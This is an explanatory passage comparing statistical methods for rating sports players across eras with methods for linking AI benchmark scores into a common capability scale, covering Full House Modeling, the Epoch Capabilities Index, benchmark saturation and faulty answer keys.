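The choice can be hard to see when researchers treat one of the three effects as random, as they often do, by assuming its values come from a bell curve centred on zero. The software then gives a single answer, and some users have concluded that the problem is solved. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove that treating one effect as random amounts to setting its straight-line trend to zero. They analysed the happiness of 54,674 Americans with six such models. Older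 people came out happier in the models that treated generation as random, but in the others happiness rose until the late twenties, stayed level and fell after the early fifties.

Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, tested three kinds of prior on 13 artificial data sets with known trends. Bell-curve priors on all three effects recovered the known trends in only four of them. In the failures, the estimated trend across birth groups was too close to zero. This happened because ten age groups observed over ten periods contain nineteen birth groups. A straight line across nineteen groups reaches more extreme values than a line of the same slope across ten, so the prior penalises it nearly seven times as heavily. Random-walk priors, which penalise only the steps between neighbouring groups, reduced this imbalance to two to one and recovered the known trends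 in ten data sets.

Boys and Philipson combine a random walk for year effects with a bell curve for players. Matsumoto did not test this combination, but it probably favours estimates with no steady change in talent. That may partly explain why cricket's year effects are nearly flat.

Berry and colleagues reduce the problem by giving players born in each decade (seven decades in hockey, twelve in baseball) their own distribution of ability, with its own average and spread. A later generation can then be better than an earlier one without violating the model's assumptions. But the averages for all decades share the same prior, so a weaker pull towards equality remains.

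### Shrinkage and the young Tiger Woods

As in cricket, the distribution of ability also pulls estimates based on short records towards an average, in this case the average for the player's generation. This effect, called shrinkage, weakens as evidence accumulates.

Tiger Woods was 21 in 1997, the last year of the golf data, and averaged 70.4 shots a round in the major tournaments. At that age the average professional is 1.8 shots worse than at his peak. Simple subtraction would give Woods a peak of 68.6, far better than the 70.42 of Jack Nicklaus, who is first on Berry and colleagues' list. Under the model, such a golfer is very improbable, so it attributes Woods's results mostly to early maturity and luck. It estimates his peak at 71.77, which puts him twentieth on the list.

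Woods went on to win fourteen more majors, so here the correction was too strong. It worked better for the baseball player Alex Rodriguez, who hit .358 in 1996 at a similar age. The model predicted .312 for the following year, and he hit .300. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it underrates the rare newcomer who really is exceptional. It can also distort comparisons between eras if a model pulls players' estimates towards the wrong average, which is another reason to give each generation its own average.

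### Gould's wall

In his 1996 book *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human ability has a limit, which he called a wall, and that every era has a few players close to it. In his account, more players get close as the population grows. The average and the weakest professionals improve a great deal, but the best have little room to improve.

Berry and colleagues found this pattern in batting averages as well as golf, with players near the bottom improving faster than those near the top. They regarded hockey and home runs as poor tests because many players in those data have other roles, such as defending or, in hockey, fighting.

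The narrowing gap is fairly strong evidence because the drift problem does not affect it. Changing *c* moves all players born in the same year by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. (The golf data lack birth dates for about a quarter of the players born before 1940, mostly weaker ones, so the early gap was probably wider than measured.) But whether the best players have improved at all does depend on *c*.

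If the best players of every era reached the same limit of ability, one could correct for the drift between eras by rating them as equal. Bradman is a problem for this assumption, because if he was near the limit, nobody else in 140 years of Test cricket has come close to it.

### Full House Modeling

Full House Modeling, Yan and colleagues' method, is named after Gould's book. It uses population figures instead of overlapping careers and has four steps.

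1. Measure how far a player stood above the season's other full-time players. For the season's best player, this depends on the gap to the runner-up and on how the other leaders are spread.
2. Convert that standing into a probability, namely the chance that the best player of a season would stand out less than this one did.
3. Assume that the major leagues contain the most talented people in the population that could have supplied players, and that results rank them in order of talent. The season's best player is then the most talented person in the whole pool. Find the level of talent that the best person in a pool of that size would fall short of with the probability from step 2.
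4. Place that talent in a common reference season and read off the statistic it would produce.

Babe Ruth's 1920 season and Barry Bonds's 2001 season, judged by home runs per at-bat, show how this works. The probability in step 2 is 98.5% for Ruth and 96.0% for Bonds, so Ruth stood further above his peers. Yan and colleagues estimate the talent pool at 2.5 million in 1920 and 11.2 million in 2001. If *q* is the share of people with more talent than the player, and *N* is the size of the pool, then

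(1 − q)^N = probability from step 2

The solution is about one person in 167 million for Ruth and one in 274 million for Bonds, so Bonds ranks higher. The two are almost equal in the reference season, where Bonds hits a home run every 10.86 at-bats and Ruth every 10.88.

The gaps are larger over whole careers. Yan and colleagues use wins above replacement, an estimate of how many more games a team won with a player than it would have won with a readily available substitute. In one version, Bonds has 154 adjusted wins, Willie Mays has 144, and Ruth has 138, even with his pitching included.

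In *Challenging Nostalgia and Performance Metrics in Baseball*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, Daniel Eck, one of the method's creators, explains why he rejects adjusting statistics only by comparison with a player's peers. In 1920 Ruth hit 54 home runs and the runner-up, George Sisler, hit 19. Hitting home runs was not yet a normal part of batting, and other players soon copied Ruth. Ranking players by their ratio to their peers implies that the Ruth of 1920 would hit nearly three times as many home runs as the second-best hitter today, which nobody expects.

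Eck's other argument starts from his estimate that only 17.8% of the young men who could ever have played in the major leagues belonged to the period up to 1950. Six of the top ten players on one list of wins above replacement began their careers in that period. If talent were equally common in all periods, the chance of six or more of the ten coming from that one would be about 1 in 290.

The Chance article criticises Berry and colleagues on the same grounds, since six of their ten best hitters for average also started before 1950. The chance of that is 1 in 38. This criticism fits their home run list badly, because Ruth is the only one of its top ten who started before 1950. Eck adds that their model does not explicitly include changes in talent. That is only partly fair, because the model has a separate distribution for each decade of birth, though it has no information about the size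 of the population.

The two methods also compare eras in different senses. Berry and colleagues describe their model as a "statistical time machine", which takes a player as he was and puts him in another season. Eck prefers to imagine that the player had grown up in the other era, with its training and style of play. Full House Modeling suits Eck's comparison because it measures how rare a talent was, so better training does not by itself raise a modern player's rating.

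### How much depends on the population estimate

The size of the pool fixes the long-run trend, as the priors do in the bridge models. In the home-run example, Ruth's season and Bonds's would have tied if the pool had grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 1920 and 2001, but the estimated factor is 4.4.

Yan and colleagues estimate the pool by dividing the number of men aged 20 to 29 in the northeastern and midwestern United States, where baseball began, by the share of major-league players who come from there. If those regions had 5 million young men and supplied half the players, the pool would be 10 million. They then adjust for wars, for the exclusion and gradual admission of Black players, and for public interest in baseball according to opinion polls. They know of no such polls before 1937, so they guess the level of interest for earlier years.

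Yan and colleagues repeated the ranking with four other versions of the pool. Each score below is the average of a player's adjusted career wins and his adjusted wins from his best seven seasons.

| Assumed talent pool | Ruth | Mays | Bonds | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 95.5 | 101.9 | 106.2 | Bonds |
| Interest measured mainly by who names baseball as favourite sport | 100.3 | 104.0 | 106.5 | Bonds |
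| Interest measured only by who names baseball as favourite sport | 105.8 | 106.1 | 105.2 | Mays |
| Interest of 90% until 1949 | 112.2 | 104.2 | 106.5 | Ruth |
| Same size in every year | 117.1 | 107.5 | 107.0 | Ruth |

The last version is clearly wrong, since the population grew and the leagues stopped excluding Black players. Yan and colleagues also prefer their original to the other versions because, for recent years, it agrees with a separate estimate based on three Latin American sources of players, while the two versions that give more weight to people's favourite sport do not.

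The rankings depend less on the assumption that the best talent reaches the major leagues than on the estimated size of the talent pool. The top six stayed in the same order in a test that assumed every tenth of the hundred most talented potential players since 1950 had chosen another career. But Ruth can rank first or fourth depending on how many young men are assumed to have wanted to play baseball in the decades before there were polls on the question.

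## How can the same idea be written for AI systems?

Full House Modeling starts from the number of people who could have become professionals, and AI systems have no such population. The method of overlapping careers only needs performers who link one period to the next. AI has those, because testers sometimes run the same system on an old benchmark and a new one.

### The cricket equation, term by term

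The simplest AI version of the cricket equation has two terms:

logit(score) = C − D

C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a system scores 50%. A system with a capability of 2 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 has a logit of 1, which is a score of 73%. C and D are on the same scale. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where puzzles and players can be rated on one scale.

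| Cricket | AI | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Batter | AI system | A new version counts as a new performer |
| Ability | Capability | |
| Runs in one innings | Score on one benchmark | A score averages many questions, so it is much less erratic |
| Year effect | Benchmark difficulty | Difficulty belongs to a test, and testers can use the test again |
| Overlapping careers | Systems tested on both old and new benchmarks | The overlap exists only if somebody runs the tests |
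| Opposing country | No separate term | Difficulty covers it |
| Home or away, match innings | No term | The nearest equivalents are the prompt, the test software and the effort setting |
| Ageing | No counterpart | A released version does not change |

The most important difference from the cricket model is the lack of an ageing term. A batter's ability changes between the ages of 20 and 35, so the cricket model has to separate his decline from a change in conditions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is a fixed set of numbers, so it is as capable now as it was then. In Epoch AI's table of results, it scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition. That gap is entirely due to the tests. When OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 in June 2023, Epoch AI estimated its ability separately, which is like treating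 Tendulkar at 20 and Tendulkar at 30 as two players.

The AI equation has no ageing curves, so it also avoids the ambiguity in the cricket ranking. In cricket, a matching tilt in the ageing curves can offset a steady drift in the year effects without changing the predictions. Adding 0.1 to the AI systems' capabilities for each year of later release would raise newer systems' predicted scores on every benchmark they share with older ones, and the predictions would no longer match the results.

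This depends on a benchmark being equally hard for systems of every generation. If its questions leaked into the training data of later systems, the benchmark would be easier for those systems, and we could not tell steady leakage from steady improvement using the scores alone. Ageing creates the same kind of ambiguity in cricket.

### Two ways to link tests

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. A board wants a grade to mean the same thing every year, but both the students and the questions change. Work on this problem led to item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

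One linking design uses shared items, so the new paper repeats some of last year's questions. If last year's students got 60% of those right and this year's get 70%, this year's students are stronger, and the board can allow for that when it judges how hard the rest of the new paper is. The other design uses shared test-takers, so one group sits both papers. If the group averages 70% on the old paper and 60% on the new one, the new paper is harder.

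When the test-takers are human students, repeated questions can leak from one year to the next, and people who sit two papers may get tired or learn from the first. An AI system does neither if the tester starts it afresh each time, so the shared test-taker design suits AI rather well. Leaks are a bigger danger for AI than in schools, because developers train their systems on huge quantities of text that may include the questions.

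Cricket can only use shared test-takers, since nobody can bat again in the conditions of 1930. AI comparisons can use shared tests as well. In a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, two scores in the same row link two benchmarks, and two scores in the same column link two systems. The method needs a path of such links between any two parts of the table. If the systems of 2023 had taken only old tests and those of 2026 only new ones, adding 5 to the estimated capability of every 2026 system and to the difficulty of every new test would not change any prediction.

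A path between two benchmarks can depend on only a few systems. Epoch AI's table covers GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and no system in it has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five systems, including two versions of GPT-4, have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Many more have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, such as GPT-5, which scored 87% on the first and 25% on the second at a medium effort setting. On these three tests, then, OTIS Mock AIME connects GPT-4 to GPT-5, much as Hutton and Sobers help to connect Bradman to Root. But the five systems that also have GSM8K scores got only 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which is too low to measure its difficulty precisely. Other benchmarks provide other paths.

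### The Rosetta Stone model

The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds one more quantity to the equation, a slope for each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is the inverse of the logit and turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability around the benchmark's difficulty. A system whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

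Slopes differ partly because some benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose every question has a slope of 1. If all of them have a difficulty of 0, a system with a capability of 1 scores 73%. If half have a difficulty of −2 and half of +2, the same system gets 95% of the easy ones and 27% of the hard ones, or 61% overall. A system with a capability of 0 scores 50% on either benchmark. The mixed benchmark therefore behaves like one with a slope just under 0.5.

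Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise in proportion to capability in the middle of the range and to flatten at the ends. They also tried a straight line limited to scores between 0 and 100%, and it fitted equally well, so the data provide only a weak test of the exact shape.

Item response theory normally works with single questions, each marked right or wrong. The Rosetta Stone model treats a whole benchmark as one item, because many testers publish only the average score. This allows it to include far more benchmarks, but makes the weight of each somewhat arbitrary. For example, MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter as one score per system. If MMLU were split into two similar halves and both were entered, it would count twice without adding new information.

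The data are 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and collected results for the rest from other sources. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five are missing. The average system has seven scores, fewer than the 12 innings of the median Test career, but luck affects each score less than it affects an innings. A single innings typically differs from the batter's average by about as much as the average itself, while on a test of 200 questions, chance typically shifts a score of 50% by only three or four percentage points. The team left out systems with three scores or fewer because they would have linked the benchmarks poorly.

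To fit the model, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores. This method, called least squares, takes a few seconds here. A small penalty discourages extreme values, much as cricket's prior on ability does. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a version of the penalty that is very weak with 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. A capability of 2.65 adds about as much to the total being minimized as missing one score by five percentage points.

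The cricket model assumes that neighbouring years are probably alike. The Rosetta Stone model doesn't use the dates when systems or benchmarks appeared, so any rise in capability it shows over time has to come from the scores.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes doesn't change the predictions either. The team fixes the zero point and unit size by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using other benchmarks instead changed the estimates very little.

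Here are some of the results. The last two columns apply the equation to two imaginary tests.

| System | Release | Capability | Score at difficulty 0, slope 1 | Score at difficulty 2.5, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 86% | 11% |
| o1 (high effort) | December 2024 | 2.28 | 91% | 34% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 89% | 23% |
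| o3 (high effort) | April 2025 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 10 points on the easy test and by 55 on the hard one. Both gaps come from the same difference in capability, 1.05 units.

The model's predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. Overall it accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, but this slightly overstates its accuracy, because some of that variation is simply between easy and hard benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, it accounts for an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. It is least accurate for systems that have specialised. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted at fixing software and worse at recognising places in pictures. The model's difficulty estimates are also unreliable for the newest benchmarks,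 on which most systems score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### A worked link

An example shows what a bridge can and can't do. Benchmark A has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. System Y scores 88% on it, a logit of 2, so Y's capability is 2. On a later benchmark, B, Y scores 27%, and a newer system, Z, scores 73%. Z hasn't been tested on A.

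The logits of the two scores on B are −1 and 1, which gives two equations:

α(2 − D) = −1

α(C − D) = 1

Here α and D are the slope and difficulty of B, and C is Z's capability. Subtracting the first from the second gives

C = 2 + 2/α

If B's slope is 1, its difficulty is 3 and Z's ability is 4. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is 2.5 and Z's ability is 3. Both sets of values reproduce all three scores exactly, because Y is the only system that took both tests, and one shared system isn't enough to determine both B's slope and its difficulty.

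Z ranks above Y in either case because it beat Y on the same test. The size of its lead is still uncertain, and that can change how Z ranks against other systems. Suppose a third system scored 97% on A and has not taken B, so it stands at 3.5. It ranks above Z if B's slope is 2 but below Z if the slope is 1.

A second bridging system helps if its capability differs from Y's. Take a weaker system that scored 73% on A, which gives it a capability of 1. On B it should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if the slope is 2. With 100 questions, luck alone moves a score of 12% by about three points, so this would be only decent evidence. A stronger system, with a capability of 3, would be far more informative, because it should score 50% on B if the slope is 1 and 73% if the slope is 2. But that system scores 95% on A, where two points of luck in either direction would put its estimated capability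 anywhere from 2.6 to 3.6. The system that is most informative about B is therefore one that A measures badly. Having many bridging systems and some benchmarks of intermediate difficulty gets around this problem.

Boys and Philipson's cricket model avoids the problem by assuming that a year multiplies every player's expected runs by the same factor, which amounts to giving every year the same slope. That would clearly be wrong for AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests systems on unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Their estimated difficulties are the same, but ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times as steep, so the slopes of 1 and 2 in the example are not extreme.

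### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same equation in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. The index now covers 264 systems and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and uses scores that developers reported for their own systems on the other 14. Nearly all of these 14 are older tests, such as GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande, so the lower part of the scale depends heavily on developers' own figures. Epoch AI accepts that developers may choose flattering results, and relies on the other two sources to reduce this bias. Those sources mostly cover newer tests, though, so they presumably help less with the systems of 2023.

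Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing. On a test with four options, 25% becomes 0% and 40% becomes 20%. If a system has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different effort settings, the index uses the highest. An ECI value therefore reflects a system's best score on each test, and those scores may come from different settings.

Until recently Epoch AI fitted the index by least squares. In November 2026 it announced a switch to a Bayesian method, which, like the cricket model, gives a range of plausible values for every capability. In least squares, a miss of five points counts the same whether the predicted score is 50% or 97%. The new method allows for more variation in the middle of the range than near the ends. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from a prediction of 50% by 10 points, the method assumes they will typically differ by 6 points at 90% and 2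 points at 99%. It also estimates noise separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

Cricket's prior pulls every batter's estimate towards the ordinary player, and a similar prior marked down the young Tiger Woods. The index's prior makes every capability within a very wide range equally plausible, so a new system far better than any before it isn't marked down for being unusual. But this prior also doesn't correct for a few lucky scores, so Epoch AI admits only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The slopes, unlike the capabilities, share a common distribution. In a case like benchmark B, with a single bridge, the estimated slope would lean towards that of a typical benchmark, and Z's estimated capability would have a wide interval.

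Epoch AI fixes the scale with two systems instead of one benchmark. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one Rosetta Stone unit about 24 points. These two values have no uncertainty because every other system's interval is relative to them.

All the estimates are calculated together, so a system's value can change when other systems take new tests. An earlier fit with 39 benchmarks put o3 at 144, and a more recent table lists it at 147, after changes to the data and to how Epoch AI handles effort settings. The cricket model's estimates also change in this way, unlike career averages, because new matches change what is known about the years and opponents that players share.

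An analyst can also use the benchmarks as anchors by keeping their estimated difficulty and slope fixed. Epoch AI does this for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. It takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each system's capability using only the benchmarks in that field.

### How much work the correction does

In cricket, the correction for years is small compared with the differences between players. In Boys and Philipson's model, a typical batter would make about 25 runs under the standard conditions, and Steve Smith would make 66. Few of the year effects are clearly different from zero, and plain career averages give much the same top thirty as the model.

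Comparing scores from different AI benchmarks without correcting for test difficulty gives nonsense. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, so the uncorrected scores would put GPT-4 far ahead. Nearly all of the information about which system is better comes from how hard the two tests are.

The differences between rival systems are also small compared with the change over time. Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry* gives the top scores in September 2026 as 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, the four-point gap between first and third equals about three and a half months of progress.

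This makes it fairly easy to put systems from different years in order. The 90% interval for o1-mini, from September 2024, runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and the one for o3, released seven months later, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. The two are far apart, whereas in cricket the intervals for Smith and the player in thirtieth place overlap almost completely. The intervals for AI systems depend on the equation being right, but only a large error in the links would reverse the order of two such systems.

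Errors in the links between systems can change the estimated distances between them. A cricket statistician estimates the drift in conditions in order to remove it, and a modest error mostly affects comparisons between distant eras. People who use an AI index often want to measure the drift in capability itself, as a measure of progress, so any error in the links directly affects their estimate. In the worked example, Z's lead over Y was twice as large with one slope as with the other. If Y and Z had been released a year apart, the estimated rate of progress would also have been twice as large, with no change in any score.

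## What happens when a benchmark saturates?

Scores near 100% are poor measurements, so they make a poor link between two tests. Cricket largely avoids this problem because an innings has no maximum score, and most innings end with the batter out, however good he is.

### Why a ceiling removes information

If a batter is equally likely to get out at every score, the standard error of his average is about that average divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of times he got out. After 100 dismissals, the standard error is therefore about 10% of his average, whether he averages 20 or 60.

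A benchmark has a fixed number of questions. If a system answers *n* questions with a success rate of *p*, luck gives its score a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A small change in *p* changes the logit by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the logit:

1 / √(*n* *p*(1 − *p*))

For a test of 100 questions, this works out as follows.

| Score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the logit | Extra correct answers from one more logit of ability |
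|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 23 |
| 75% | 4.3 points | 0.23 | 16 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 | 6 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.46 | 3 |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 0.71 | 1.3 |

Luck moves scores less near the top of a benchmark, by only a point or two, but the score differences between systems shrink even faster. It would take nearly 1,300 questions to measure the ability of a system scoring 98% as precisely as 100 questions measure the ability of one scoring 50%.

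For high scores, the standard error of the logit is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of wrong answers. The number of wrong answers therefore limits precision, as the number of dismissals does for a cricket batting average. A system that scores 98 out of 100 has only two wrong answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.71. That figure understates the uncertainty, because the error is larger upward than downward. The system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%, or a logit between 2.6 and 6.0.

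### Wrong answer keys create a false ceiling

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A system that always knows the right answer then scores 97%, so that is the real ceiling. A score of 96% means 96 correct answers to 97 sound questions, which is odds of 96 to 1 and a logit of about 4.6. At face value, 96% means odds of 24 to 1 and a logit of 3.2. (This assumes that the system never gives the wrong answer in the key, though it could do so by guessing or by having memorised the key.)

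Wrong answer keys also make differences between strong systems look smaller. A rival that scores 94% is 0.4 logits behind when all questions are counted, but 1.1 behind when only those with correct keys are. For a system that scores 50%, leaving out the questions with wrong keys changes the logit by only 0.06.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. A score of 96% has a corrected logit of 3.9 if 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, but 5.3 if 3.5% are wrong.

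At least 2% of the answer keys in a large sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, seem to be wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same sample, but this method caught only 34 of those errors. Adding the 29 newly found errors to the 85 gives 114, or 2.1% of the sample.

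Programming tests can have false ceilings too. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which systems fix real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that systems often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

Errors can be far more common in tests that few people can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If no system could score on those problems before the June corrections, the highest possible score was about 67%, and a system that scored 40% had solved about 60% of the sound problems. Counting only the sound problems moves that system's logit from −0.4 to 0.4, so errors on this scale matter even in the middle of the range.

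A statistician could allow for a false ceiling by using a curve that levels off below 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors can make scores level off early, but the curve in their Rosetta Stone model always rises to 100%. The scores alone might not reveal the right ceiling, so someone has to check the answer key to find out whether leading systems stuck at 96% are being held back by errors in the key or by a few very hard questions.

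### Is a perfect score like a not-out innings?

Boys and Philipson treat a score of 25 not out as "at least 25". One could treat a perfect benchmark score the same way, as a lower bound on ability.

A truly perfect score can be treated as a lower bound. A system with a success rate of 97% would get all 100 questions right on a 100-question test only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score suggests a success rate of at least 97%, or a logit of at least 3.5. Capping the score at 99.5% instead gives the system a logit of exactly 5.29, which repeats Wood's mistake of counting not-out innings as finished. The Rosetta Stone model comes closer to using a lower bound because it compares scores rather than logits. Predictions of 99% and 99.99% both fit a perfect score well, so an old perfect score barely lowers the estimate for a strong system.

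A lower bound is enough to rank the system above clearly weaker ones. If another system scored 60% on the same 100 questions, its logit is 0.4, give or take 0.2, and the order is not in doubt. Because the lower bound sets no upper limit, results on a harder test can then be used to estimate how far above it the stronger system is.

But a lower bound can't distinguish between two systems that both have perfect scores. It also links the old benchmark to the next one only weakly. Suppose a system with an ability of at least 3.5 scores 30% on a new benchmark with a slope of 1. The new benchmark's difficulty is then at least 4.3, with no upper limit. Any ability estimated through that benchmark alone also has only a lower bound.

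Not-outs are less of a problem in cricket than saturation is on benchmarks, because nearly every regular batter also has many dismissals, while the best systems on a saturated benchmark hardly ever fail. Even if every innings stopped at 30 runs, there would still be plenty of information to compare batters. A batter who averages 60 would get out before reaching 30 in about 39% of his innings, and one who averages 30 in about 63%.

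If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97%, which looks like an ordinary score. An analyst who doesn't know about the wrong keys will treat 97% as an exact measurement of the system's ability, when it is only a lower bound.

### When almost every system fails

The formula for the standard error is symmetrical around 50%, so a score of 2% is as imprecise as one of 98%. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives a recent example of very low scores. The benchmark consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two problems, and four other systems scored 0%.

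A system that solved none of the 68 problems could still have a success rate of 4%. Astra's lead over any one of the other systems is also weak evidence that it is better. If two equally good systems solved two problems between them, there would be a one in four chance that a given one of them had solved both.

Low scores also make it hard to estimate how difficult a benchmark is. Suppose systems with a capability of 2.5 score 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is 6.4 if its slope is 1, but 3.8 if its slope is 3. A later system that scored 50% would therefore have a capability of either 6.4 or 3.8, depending on the slope.

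Ho and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates some difficulties, and these overestimates come from scores on the flat part of the curve. Say the slope is 3 and a system with a capability of 2.5 scores 1%. A difficulty of 4 predicts that score almost exactly. A difficulty of 3 predicts 18%, which is 17 points too high, but a difficulty of 5 predicts 0.06%, which is off by less than one point. The score therefore rules out difficulties that are too low but is only weak evidence against ones that are too high.

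The capability estimate for the first system to do well on such a benchmark may be too high. It should settle once several systems of different strengths have scored in the middle of the range, if the benchmark doesn't saturate before then.

### How fast do benchmarks saturate?

The best score on FrontierMath rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in less than two years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3, and a score of 40.7% by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), reports 94% by September 2026. In August 2025, Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and he was more optimistic than most other forecasters.

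Part of the rise in 2026 may come from the corrected answer keys. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right under the old keys, a score of 40% then was equivalent to 60% under the corrected ones, so the corrections could account for 20 of the 54 points. Going from 60% to 94%, a gain of about 2.3 logits, in nine months is still very quick.

Scores on other tests are rising at a similar speed. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Todd expected systems to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

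Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 is the broadest, and 14 of the 29 are in the highest band. The count rests on an index for each benchmark:

index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the first and fifth systems, divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. The index does not depend on how high the scores are, so a benchmark whose leaders bunch together at 40% could also count as highly saturated.

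The team calculates the standard error in this index in an unusual way, treating a test of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. Otherwise the very largest tests would appear to have almost no noise. For the top three scores on GPQA Diamond, which has about 200 questions, the index is 0.99 under this rule and 0.89 with the full number of questions, so the test looks saturated either way.

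Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The high share among newer benchmarks suggests that most saturation happens early.

Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the leading systems at the time of the study.

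### Which questions still separate systems?

A benchmark can saturate for some systems and not others. MMLU no longer separates the leading systems well, but it still works for weaker ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 49 versions of language models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, and only 1,032 (7%) were answered correctly by all 49. The other questions can separate at least some of these models, except any that all 49 got wrong. The number that can do so is probably somewhat smaller than this suggests, because answers were limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) and some cut-off answers were marked wrong. MMLU can therefore still help to link older and smaller systems.

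Some questions in a saturated test may still help measure strong systems. Suppose a system gets each of 90 easy questions right 99.5% of the time and each of 10 hard ones right half the time. It scores about 95%, but the 10 hard questions provide 85% of the information about its ability.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use such differences by estimating a separate difficulty and slope for each of 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. When they test a new model, they choose each question to be as informative as possible given the model's answers so far. They found that 50 questions per benchmark were enough for a reliable estimate. The method needs results for individual questions, which testers often don't publish.

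One danger is that the hardest questions are often the faulty ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions that twelve models had answered. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw each question and its answer key but not the models' answers.

| Questions audited | Number | Suspect after a second review |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
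| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, found a similar pattern. It counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of ten people gave it. By that standard, 13% of all the questions had a disputed answer, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. In one case the official answer was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given.

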